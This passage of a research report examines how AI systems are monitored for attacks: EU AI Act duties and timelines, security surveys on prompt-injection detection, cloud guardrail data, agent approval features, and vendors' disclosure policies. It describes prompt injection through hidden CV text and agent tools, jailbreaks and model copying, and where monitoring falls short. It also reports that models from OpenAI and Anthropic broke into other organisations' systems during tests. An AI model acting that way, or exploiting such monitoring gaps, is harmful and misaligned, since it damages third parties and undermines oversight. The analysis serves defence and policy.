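Nolte and colleagues conclude in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that robustness and cybersecurity both demand resilience against disruptions to performance, and they identify shortcomings in the provisions. Their reading fits evasion and poisoning well, but it fits model copying less well because the victim's model keeps working normally.

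Summaries of Article 15 tend to make it sound less demanding than it is. The European Commission's explanation, which is not legally binding, mentions measures to "prevent" attacks but leaves out detection and response. The checklist in Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* covers whether the company has completed and recorded its tests. A company could complete the checklist before selling the product and never look for attacks afterwards. The checklist also applies the article to deployers, although Article 16 makes the provider responsible.

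The software company would find it hard to defend performance monitoring alone. Article 15 treats attackers separately from faults and explicitly mentions detection, so the company would have to explain why detection is inappropriate for a tool that reads files from strangers. But it could argue that scanning its training data and filtering for hidden text are enough. The Act does not specify how much detection must happen while the system is in use, or require an analyst to read the alerts. The supermarket has a stronger case for performance monitoring alone, as long as the instructions do not mention attacks and it has no reason to suspect one.

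Of the four degrees of adoption, the Act clearly requires logs, and Article 15 points towards automatic detection and a response. The Act also requires deployers to give competent people the authority to oversee a high-risk system, but the supermarket could meet this requirement with a recruiter who checks the tool's recommendations and doesn't know what prompt injection is.

### The timetable after the Omnibus

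The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Omnibus postponed both dates when it came into force, less than a week before the first. The main dates below come from the Omnibus and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

| Date | What begins or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
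| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on certain AI systems that create intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses such as recruitment and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

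The postponement covers Articles 12, 15, 19 and 26. Articles 72 and 73 are in a later chapter of the Act, so on a literal reading they have applied since August 2026. But they concern high-risk systems, and the Omnibus also postponed the rules that define those systems. A provider could conclude that it has nothing to monitor or report under Articles 72 and 73 yet, and the 2027 deadline for guidance on monitoring plans supports that reading.

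Systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. According to the Omnibus, the exemption also covers later copies of the same model. If the software company releases its CV-screening tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the unchanged tool without meeting the new duties. This gives companies a reason not to redesign an old system, even if doing so would make it more secure. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

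The December 2026 ban may give the provider of an image generator a legal reason to look for jailbreaks a year before the maker of a CV-screening tool has one. The ban covers a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make the banned images and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards, including ways to correct misuse it has observed or others have reported. The introduction to the Omnibus suggests prompt guardrails and abuse detection as possible safeguards, and says providers should respond when users get around them.

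### The missing standards

"Harmonised standards" are meant to turn phrases such as "where appropriate" into technical instructions. If a company follows one, the authorities presume that it complies with the part of the Act that the standard covers. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including logging and cybersecurity.

The Omnibus attributes the postponement partly to this work running late and partly to delays in setting up national authorities. White & Case wrote after the Omnibus took effect that many of the standards and guidelines were still in development. Until the cybersecurity standard is ready, the software company has to decide for itself how much detection is appropriate, and a regulator may later disagree.

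### The most capable models and the Commission's requests

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers must test these models, including by attacking them, and must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models and their physical infrastructure from cyberattacks. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that releasing a model under an open licence does not remove these duties.

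The Act's introduction lists model theft and attempts to get around safety measures among the dangers providers should consider. It does not make clear whether "theft" includes copying a model through queries. A provider that wanted to investigate such copying could cite Article 55, but it already has a commercial reason to investigate.

Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice or by another method of their choice (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Under the code's safety and security chapter, providers commit to reporting a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days.

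The Commission first used its investigatory powers under the AI Act in August 2026. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that it had sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, which is probably a mistake, since Borak had reported them three days earlier.

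It is less clear how many companies had to answer questions about security. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered safeguards against physical, human and AI-related risks, outside evaluations, and how providers monitor the use of their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If Mondaq is right, far fewer than 30 companies may have received questions about monitoring. However, Arab 48 reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about safety and security.

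The Commission has not named the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, said the Commission did not write to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received demands for information because the Commission found their voluntary accounts inadequate.

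Both companies had disclosed that their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, a Commission official said the incidents showed the importance of "necessary monitoring activities by the developers". The official was talking about a developer's own models attacking others, so the Commission's questions may concern models' conduct more than outside attackers. Hardwareluxx reports that experts doubt whether the Act covers tests before a model's release, while a Commission representative thinks it can if the effects reach the EU market. The requests do not imply that any company broke the law.

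### Voluntary guidance from the UK, ETSI and NIST

The UK government's 2025 code of practice on AI cybersecurity is more direct about monitoring than the AI Act. To follow it, organisations that operate AI systems must log the actions of systems and users, analyse the logs for anomalies, security breaches and unexpected behaviour, and monitor performance for changes that could affect security. The code would give the supermarket a reason to search for attacks even if the software company's instructions never mentioned them. But the code is voluntary, and there is no penalty for ignoring it.

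ETSI, a European standards body, based a technical specification on the UK code in 2025 and then developed it into a European standard, EN 304 223. The standard keeps the code's principle that operators should monitor a system's behaviour. A customer can make the standard binding by writing it into a contract. ETSI did not produce it as a harmonised standard for the AI Act, so following it does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act.

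NIST published a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI in December 2025. The profile applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI systems, including the part on detection, which covers continuous monitoring and the analysis of suspicious events. It is voluntary for private companies, although a customer or regulator could ask them to follow it.

The clearest instructions to look for attackers are therefore in documents that bind nobody, while the binding law leaves companies more room to decide.

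### Does the law lead companies to monitor?

Companies may prepare for a duty years before it applies, because a product on sale in December 2027 needs its logging designed well before then. Their advisers show some signs of preparing. Lewis Silkin discusses Article 15 in its guidance on contracts, and the appliedAI Institute has matched engineering tools to the logging requirements. This suggests that companies want such advice, but doesn't show that any of them has begun to monitor a model for attacks.

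Evidence from companies is weaker. TechInformed links European rules to growing pressure on security teams. The survey it reports found that 45 per cent of organisations had documented AI security policies and only 14 per cent enforced and audited them, but the figures do not show whether a law prompted either group to act.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their models' break-ins before the public learned of them, according to officials quoted by The Indian Express. This reporting by two of the largest developers is the strongest sign of the Act's influence. They had been required to report serious incidents since August 2025, though the Commission could not yet enforce the requirement. The requirement may have prompted them to contact the Commission, but they may also have wanted to protect their relationship with a regulator.

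Much of the monitoring in the earlier cases began for reasons other than the AI Act. Microsoft was already checking Azure OpenAI for abuse when it discovered the stolen keys in July 2024, days before the Act entered into force. Anthropic looks for attempts to copy its models mainly to protect its business. Companies had known for some time that the Act was coming, so it may have influenced Microsoft's decision to sell threat protection for AI, but customers also had other reasons to buy it.

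The Omnibus postponed the deadline for tools such as CV screeners by 16 months, so researchers could test whether the high-risk duties lead companies to monitor their models. If many companies were monitoring because of the Act, some should have delayed their projects after July 2026, while those that sell only outside the EU should have carried on as before. To compare the two groups, researchers would need to know when each company planned and installed its monitoring.

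Critics can object that even if the law leads companies to keep logs, nobody will read them. To avoid a fine, a company has to show an inspector that its logs exist and go back six months, which costs much less than paying analysts to study them. The objection is plausible, given the gap the survey found between written and enforced policies.

Unread logs would still be useful after someone discovered an attack. If a recruiter noticed white text in one CV, the software company could search the previous six months for the same sentence and tell the employers who had received it. This would work only if the company had recorded the text the tool read as well as the score, and Article 12 does not clearly require that.

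## What organisations had installed by 2026

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will not begin until December 2027 at the earliest, so the monitoring that organisations had by autumn 2026 was largely voluntary. Several surveys asked security staff about it. In the two with the most specific questions, 31 per cent of respondents to one said their organisations logged and monitored prompts, and 23 per cent of respondents to the other said theirs monitored agents. In each survey, fewer than 20 per cent said their organisations tried to detect prompt injection. Both surveys were small, and changing the wording of a question can double the percentage.

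### Three surveys compared

IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) reports a survey of 113 CISOs that the advisory firm ran in April and May with Artico Search, a recruitment company. BCG's *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026) draws on a survey of 302 people that the consultancy ran in March with GLG, which connects businesses with paid experts. Only 70 of them answered the question about controls for AI.

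The security company Darktrace surveyed a much larger group, more than 1,500 IT security leaders in 14 countries, for *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

| Survey | Sample | Sponsor's interest | Wording | Share | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IANS and Artico | 113 CISOs, April–May 2026 | Advises and recruits security executives | "Prompt logging and monitoring" | 31% | 22–40% |
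| | | | "Prompt-injection detection and defenses" | 19% | 12–26% |
| | | | "Output filtering or response guardrails" | 15% | 8–22% |
| BCG and GLG | 70 of 302 respondents, March 2026 | Sells consulting and access to experts | "AI agent monitoring and logging", in use | 23% | 13–33% |
| | | | "Prompt injection detection", in use | 16% | 7–25% |
| Darktrace | More than 1,500 security leaders, 2026 edition | Sells products that protect AI | "Model monitoring or drift detection" | 42% | 40–44% |
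| | | | "Prompt filtering or other input/output controls" | 34% | 32–36% |

The intervals show how far chance alone could move each result. For a share *p* of *n* respondents, the interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The 19 per cent in the IANS survey has a standard error of √(0.19 × 0.81 / 113), or 0.037. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a 95 per cent margin of error of 7 percentage points either way. BCG's 16 per cent represents only 11 people, so four more positive answers would have raised it to 21 per cent.

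The IANS and BCG figures for injection detection are close, and their intervals overlap almost completely. This mildly supports a rate in the teens among the kinds of people who answer such surveys.

### The effect of a few words

Darktrace's figure of 42 per cent combines two kinds of monitoring, so it does not show that monitoring for attacks was much more widely adopted. The question was about security controls, but an engineer who only checks whether the bank's chatbot is giving worse answers could choose "model monitoring or drift detection", as could an analyst who looks for attackers.

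BCG asked respondents what stage they had reached with each control. It found that 23 per cent had agent monitoring in use and another 37 per cent were piloting it. Counting pilots as adoption, though a pilot might cover only one agent for a month, raises the figure for agent monitoring to 60 per cent and the figure for injection detection from 16 to 43 per cent.

Even within one survey, similar questions can give different results. In the IANS data, 16 per cent of organisations use adversarial testing, in which testers attack their own AI systems, but 29 per cent have done it at some point. Some organisations may have hired a testing firm only once, before a launch.

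Survey questions about AI policies vary even more. IANS found that 66 per cent of organisations had a stand-alone AI policy, while 37 per cent of Darktrace's respondents said they had a formal policy for the safe and secure use of AI, down from 45 per cent in 2025. Companies rarely abolish such policies, and a fall of eight points is unlikely to be due to chance in samples this large. The mix of respondents probably changed, or they became stricter about what counts as a policy, so comparing two editions of the survey is a poor way to measure progress.

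Survey results differ most between questions about any control at all and questions about a complete programme. Only 4 per cent of Darktrace's respondents said they had no controls for generative AI. A year earlier, a survey of more than 100 senior security leaders by SandboxAQ, another security vendor, found that 6 per cent had a "comprehensive, AI-native security strategy" (BetaNews, *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place*, 2025).

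### Why the intervals are too narrow

The formula applies to a random sample of all organisations, which none of these surveys used. People decide whether to answer, and those who work on AI security are likely to find the subject more interesting.

Suppose a firm surveys 1,000 CISOs, of whom 100 have injection detection. A fifth of those 100 reply, but only a tenth of the other 900. The firm finds that 20 of its 110 respondents have injection detection, and reports a rate of 18 per cent with an interval of 11 to 25 per cent. The true rate of 10 per cent is outside that interval. Surveying more CISOs would narrow the interval but would not correct the error.

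The bias can also go the other way, because a vendor's survey may attract people who are looking for a product because they have no protection. BCG does not explain on its slide why 232 of its 302 respondents are missing from the question about controls, so it is impossible to tell which way that result is biased.

Vendors also choose the survey questions and how to present the answers. Netskope (2026), a security company, surveyed 1,253 professionals and listed continuous visibility into AI activity among its priorities for customers. In *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 500 security professionals, HiddenLayer urges organisations to adopt runtime monitoring, which it sells. The Cloud Security Alliance reported that nearly half of organisations had experienced an incident related to AI agents. Zenity, which sells security for agents, commissioned that report. The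 IBM Institute for Business Value worked with Palo Alto Networks on a survey of 1,000 executives, and both IBM and Palo Alto Networks sell security services.

Steve Martano of Artico Search similarly complains in IANS (2026) that most data on AI risk come from vendors. IANS has less reason than a software vendor to exaggerate the need for a particular tool, but it sells advice on closing the gaps it reports.

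### Leaks by staff and attacks by outsiders

A company can log prompts without thinking about attackers. The publisher O'Reilly surveyed 209 security professionals in September 2026. Data leaking through commercial AI tools was among the main concerns of 49 per cent, while only 11 per cent were worried about prompt injection, according to Help Net Security's *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (2026). In Google Cloud's *The State of AI Security & Governance* (2025), which summarises a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 52 per cent of organisations named sensitive data exposure as their main risk, far more than named prompt injection.

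Companies install controls that match this concern. In Darktrace's survey, the most common were restrictions on who may use AI tools (60 per cent) and data loss prevention software (54 per cent), which looks for confidential information leaving the company. IANS found that 56 per cent detected or blocked unauthorised AI sites.

Some of the 31 per cent in the IANS survey who log and monitor prompts may therefore be recording what their own staff type into a commercial chatbot. If the bank did this, it could catch an employee who pasted in a customer's mortgage application, but not a stranger trying to jailbreak the chatbot on its website, because those prompts go to a different system. None of the three surveys in the table distinguishes between these two kinds of monitoring.

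Mike Loukides of O'Reilly thinks 11 per cent is too low. He cites a study that found hidden text meant to trick AI systems in about 1 per cent of résumés. At that rate, an employer with 400 applicants would receive about four such résumés. But a security team may never hear about them, because recruiters run the screening tool and the damage is a bad interview list rather than a data breach.

### Do more controls mean less harm?

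BCG says that high adoption of controls is "well correlated with mitigating AI threats". It compared respondents who had at least seven active controls with those who had three or fewer, and asked both groups whether particular threats had caused a "significant" impact.

| Threat | Significant impact, 7 or more controls (18 people) | Significant impact, 0 to 3 controls (26 people) |
|---|---|---|
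| Exploitation of vulnerabilities | 24% | 46% |
| Data leaking to AI tools | 29% | 36% |
| Shadow AI (staff using AI tools their employer has not approved) | 18% | 30% |

The group with more controls reported less harm from all three threats, but both groups are very small. No whole number of people out of 18 gives 24 per cent, but four out of 17 does, so one person probably did not answer. The 46 per cent in the other group matches 12 out of 26.

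If controls made no difference, the probability of a gap at least as unlikely as four out of 17 against 12 out of 26 would be about 20 per cent, according to Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups. The rough 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 50 percentage points in favour of the group with more controls to 5 points against it. The other two gaps are smaller, so the evidence for them is weaker still.

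"Active" also seems to include pilots. The shares of respondents who had each control in use add up to about two controls per person, or roughly 145 among 70 people. But the 18 people with at least seven active controls and the 26 in the middle with at least four would have at least 230 between them. A company could apparently count as a high adopter while it was still testing all of its controls.

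Even a reliable correlation would not explain why these organisations suffered less. Those with seven controls may have larger budgets and better backups, which reduce the harm from any incident. Their security leaders may also be reluctant to say that controls they chose had failed. The results cover only three of the seven types of threat in BCG's survey. None of the three is specifically an attack on a deployed model, and two are mainly about employees' behaviour.

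In BCG's favour, organisations with more controls should notice more incidents. This would make them appear to suffer more harm, so the true benefit of the controls could be larger than the survey suggests. But a survey of 70 people cannot separate that effect from the others.

Better evidence would come from following many organisations over several years. In Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* (2026), Sanmi Koyejo, who leads an AI research laboratory at Stanford, discussed a related comparison between organisations with technically specific security frameworks and those with broader governance. He said that no large studies had yet tracked their incident rates over time.

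IANS reports a similar pattern. CISOs with mature AI security programmes rated their present risk at 3.7 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.8 for those with immature programmes. These figures have similar problems, because the same people judged both their programmes and their risk, and a confident CISO would tend to give favourable answers to both questions.

### What Zeltser and Yu found

Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, and Sounil Yu, who created a widely used chart for planning cyber defences, opened a survey in July 2026. They asked which parts of an AI system organisations protect, where the protection comes from and who decides. SANS Institute's *The AI Security Decisions No One Has Benchmarked Yet* (2026) describes ten questions that take about five minutes. Anybody whose job included securing AI could answer, and Zeltser, in *Benchmark Your AI Security Decisions*, asked readers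 to share the survey with colleagues. More than 300 people completed it.

This method favours people who already follow Zeltser and Yu or attend the same conferences. The two men also have a framework to promote, the AI Defense Matrix, which maps eight classes of AI asset against six security functions, including detection and response. But the framework is free, so they have less to gain from alarming results than a company selling a product.

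Respondents named four sources of protection. Zeltser gives the order, from most to least common:

1. general-purpose security tools and processes that the organisation already had
2. security features built in by AI and cloud providers
3. controls that the organisation built itself
4. products made specifically for AI security.

Zeltser was surprised by this order, given how many AI security products are on sale. The order makes sense for attacks that resemble older ones. The bank's existing tools can detect a stolen key being used from an unfamiliar address, but they are much less likely to detect a jailbreak.

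The survey also found that the orchestration layer, runtime data and agent identity, which make agents possible, were the assets least likely to have a dedicated control, meaning one set up specifically for that asset. In the bank's chatbot, the orchestration layer connects the model to the card system. The runtime data are the customer's messages, the documents the model retrieves, and anything it has stored from earlier. The agent's identity is the set of credentials it uses to look up a balance or freeze a card.

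An analyst would also look in these assets for an indirect prompt injection, since the instruction arrives in the runtime data and takes effect through the agent's tools. An asset without a dedicated control may still have some protection. For example, a general log of access to the card system would record that the chatbot froze a card, though it might not include the letter containing the instruction.

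Respondents seemed aware of the gap, and most often named runtime data and agents' identities when Zeltser and Yu asked for their main worry. Almost nobody named AI-generated code, although it was the most widespread asset and fewer than half of the organisations that had it gave it a dedicated control. Organisations therefore do not reliably install controls for the assets they worry about.

### Who is responsible when an alert arrives

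In Mink and colleagues' interviews, a data scientist at a bank assumed that the security team would handle attacks but had never worked with it. Zeltser and Yu's results suggest that unclear responsibility is still common. The CISO or central security leadership was primarily accountable for AI security decisions at fewer than half of the organisations. One in eight respondents said that several leaders shared accountability and none had the main responsibility, and another one in eight said that their organisation had not yet decided who was accountable.

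Organisations that had not settled accountability were about twice as likely as those with an accountable CISO to report no dedicated control for any AI asset. Zeltser concludes that many of them have not yet made a deliberate decision about securing AI. That is plausible, but it rests on only about 38 people, one eighth of the 300 surveyed. A small company may also have neither a CISO nor the money for dedicated controls, in which case appointing somebody would not be enough to get controls in place.

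More people are often involved in deploying AI than in securing it. Help Net Security's *Governance maturity defines enterprise AI confidence* describes dedicated AI teams, IT departments and mixed groups all taking part in decisions about deployment. In the O'Reilly survey, the biggest worry about agents was excessive permissions or no obvious owner, followed by poor monitoring.

These two worries are connected. Suppose the bank's marketing department builds an agent that answers customers' emails, and one night an alert shows that the agent is sending customer records to an unknown address. The analyst on duty needs to know whether the address belongs to a new supplier and whether she may switch the agent off. If nobody owns the agent, she has to find its developer to learn either, or stop it without knowing what else depends on it.

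IANS found that 74 per cent of CISOs who were optimistic about managing AI risk over the next two years said their company had clearly defined who owned AI governance, compared with 40 per cent of pessimists. The optimists were also more likely to control the AI security budget, at 81 per cent compared with 50 per cent. Their optimism doesn't show that their companies were better protected, because a new budget gives a CISO reason to be hopeful before any of it is spent.

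None of these surveys measures how many organisations have reached the fourth degree of adoption, where a person investigates alerts and can act on them. The closest figures come from a poll by ISACA, an association for IT audit and governance professionals, reported in *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape*. In the poll, 11 per cent of respondents said that people intervened in AI decisions only when alerted to a possible issue. Another 20 per cent did not know how people at their organisation oversaw AI decisions. The poll covers every kind of AI decision, so an alert could be about a faulty answer or an attack.

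### What Orca saw in its customers' cloud accounts

Orca Security sells software that inspects the settings of companies' cloud systems, so its data does not depend on what a CISO remembers or wants to admit. Its *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026) uses data that the software collected from more than 1,200 organisations between April and June 2026.

Orca found that 57.1 per cent of organisations using Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted AI models, had not configured its guardrails. This percentage is probably based on far fewer organisations than the 1,200 in Orca's whole sample. Orca counts 786 Bedrock agents, an average of roughly 15 for each organisation using the service, which implies about 52 organisations. It also says that the agents are spread across 8 per cent of organisations, which would be 96 if it means 8 per cent of the whole sample. If the percentage is based on 52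 organisations, its 95 per cent interval would be 44 to 71 per cent.

The report's summary says that these organisations "run agents without guardrails", which is more than the data show. Orca checked only for Bedrock's own guardrails, so a bank that sent every prompt through its own filter or another company's would still count as having none. The figure also doesn't show how many of these organisations kept logs.

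About 43 per cent of Bedrock users had therefore configured guardrails, well above the 15 per cent of CISOs in the IANS survey who reported output filtering or response guardrails. The observed rate is higher than the self-reported one, even though people usually make themselves look better in self-reports. This may be partly because Bedrock users are building their own applications, while some of the CISOs' companies only buy finished chatbots. Some CISOs may also not know what their developers have switched on.

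Orca's data on API keys relate more directly to a known attack. Orca found that 28.4 per cent of organisations using OpenAI's software had at least one key in an insecure location, up from 20 per cent in its 2024 report. The share rose from 13 to 40 per cent for Anthropic's software and fell from 35 to about 25 per cent for Hugging Face's. Orca also found that 94 per cent of Azure OpenAI deployments still relied on keys, although Microsoft lets software prove its identity without one.

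Orca has a commercial reason to stress such weaknesses, and at least one of its claims goes beyond its source. It says victims of LLMjacking faced charges of $46,000 a day in "observed cases", but Brucato had calculated that amount as a possible maximum. Orca's customers are also unusual because they have already bought a cloud security product. If that makes them more careful than average, insecure keys may be even more common elsewhere.

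Company documents offer another check on self-reports. Security Magazine's *Report Finds AI Security Fails to Match AI Usage* (2026) describes a Guardrail Technologies study of how companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, document their use of AI and the security measures around it. The study found that security had not kept up with use. But companies have good reasons not to publish details of how they detect attacks, so a control's absence from a document is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

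### Which controls come with agents

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and sorted their security features into five categories.

| Feature | How it works | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Scope limits | The user sets which files, services or networks the agent can reach | 16 |
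| Approval | The user accepts or rejects individual actions | 15 |
| Policies | The user writes rules for the agent | 14 |
| Trust labels | The user marks which data sources to trust | 0 |
| Intent checks | A model checks each action against the user's request | 0 |

Intent checks are the closest of these to automatic detection of prompt injection. Wang and colleagues found five papers on such checks, but no system that used them.

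They argue that developers have learned from experience that people are more reliable than automated checks. A user's request is often too vague to check an action against, and an attacker who can deceive the agent may also deceive the model that guards it. But there are other possible explanations. Intent checks are new, add cost and delay, and can block legitimate work. The review relied on public documentation, and developers may keep some defences secret so that attackers cannot prepare for them.

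Approval is less effective if users stop reading the requests. Wang and colleagues say that a single programming task can produce dozens of them, and compare this with web browser security warnings, where users clicked through more than 90 per cent. The researchers also cite an experimental system that asked for approval only when an action seemed risky. It stopped every targeted attack in controlled tests and reduced usefulness by only 2 per cent, but none of the 21 systems used this method.

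The review has no category for logs, so it does not show how many of the systems record what their agents do. It also covers only the features a product offers, which customers may not have switched on. Sixteen of the 21 systems have scope limits, but only 17 per cent of respondents in BCG's survey were using guardrails for agents' actions. The person who approves an action is usually the agent's user, who may not report a strange request, so the security team could remain unaware that the same hidden instruction had reached 50 employees.

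### IBM's figures on breaches

Other companies often quote IBM's annual report on the cost of data breaches as a reason to monitor AI. Orca cites the 2025 edition's findings that 20 per cent of organisations that had suffered a breach attributed it at least partly to shadow AI, and that breaches involving shadow AI cost $670,000 more on average.

The first figure, one in five, applies only to organisations that had a breach. In Help Net Security's summary, a briefing by the AIUC-1 Consortium, which promotes a security standard for AI agents, appears to apply the same figure to all organisations. If half of all organisations had a breach in a given period, the correct share of all organisations would be one in ten.

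The briefing attributes the higher cost to slow detection and the difficulty of working out what had leaked. That would be a reason to monitor, but the comparison does not prove that these factors caused the difference. A company whose staff use unapproved AI tools may have weak controls in general, which would make any breach more expensive. Shadow AI also mostly involves employees giving data to other companies' models, so it is little evidence of how often outsiders attack an organisation's own deployed models.

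### Vendors that accept reports of attacks

Organisations can also learn of attacks from researchers who find and report weaknesses, if there is a way to report them. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for such a channel at 264 companies that make AI products. They found no established policy for receiving reports at 96 (36 per cent), and only 48 (18 per cent) explicitly mentioned AI weaknesses.

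They divided the companies into three groups:

- 46 explained which reports about AI they would accept
- 115 accepted security reports but did not mention AI
- 103 rejected reports about AI or had no channel for reports.

Of the last group, 96 companies had no reporting channel, so only about seven had one and turned AI reports away. Companies were much more likely to say nothing about AI reports than to refuse them. A researcher who could copy a model through queries would often have had to guess whether the company counted this as a vulnerability, much as Skylight Cyber did with Cylance in 2019.

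Companies that did take a position were more willing to accept reports of some attacks than others. Model copying was in scope in 90 per cent of cases, evasion in 80 per cent and prompt injection in 71 per cent, but jailbreaking in only 27 per cent. Copying harms the vendor directly, which may help to explain why it was in scope most often. Jailbreaks are easy to find and hard to fix for good, so a company that paid for each one could receive thousands of reports.

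A policy of inviting outside reports doesn't show that a company monitors its models, and a company without one may still study its logs closely. Piao and colleagues also compared old versions of the policies with research papers and public incidents, and found that vendors tended to address AI weaknesses after researchers had, and after real incidents.

### Monitoring that comes with other products

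Existing tools came first and specialist products last in Zeltser and Yu's results, partly because existing tools are easier to buy. A bank that already uses Microsoft's cloud can turn on Defender's alerts for AI without choosing a new supplier, negotiating a contract or training analysts on another interface. A specialist product has to offer enough extra protection to justify that work.

Buyers may also find it hard to tell the specialists apart. According to SANS Institute, the companies exhibiting at 2026's security conferences all advertised AI security, but they used the term for very different products. Zeltser said he could not match the sales pitches to the controls a company needs. Yu blamed the number of new start-ups, now that AI has made it easy to launch a product.

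BCG's survey shows a similar preference for large suppliers. Of all 302 respondents, 63 per cent said they got AI tools from established security platforms such as Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Microsoft, 39 per cent from large cloud providers and only 29 per cent from start-ups. These figures seem to be mainly about tools that use AI to do security work, so they show more about buying habits than about how organisations protect models.

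Large security companies have bought many of the specialist start-ups. Cisco announced in August 2024 that it would acquire Robust Intelligence, which tested and protected AI models. Palo Alto Networks announced its purchase of Protect AI in April 2025. In September 2025, Check Point announced a deal to buy Lakera, which made a detector for prompt injection. The same month, Cato Networks announced that it had bought Aim Security, which discovered EchoLeak. The buyers can add the start-ups' detectors to products that thousands of customers already own.

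Insurers may push companies in the same direction. *AI Security Exposure Benchmark 2026* (2026), from Pentera, which sells security testing, says that cyber insurance providers are driving the adoption of security tools. That claim is about security tools in general, and an insurer may ask only whether a company has a tool.

Bundling means an organisation doesn't have to find a separate product, but someone still has to switch the feature on and deal with its alerts. Every organisation in Orca's sample that used Bedrock had access to its guardrails, and more than half had not configured them. Bundling could also make future surveys harder to interpret. If the bank's security supplier adds injection detection to a product the bank already has, the bank's CISO could report next year that it has the control, even if no analyst has ever opened one of the alerts.
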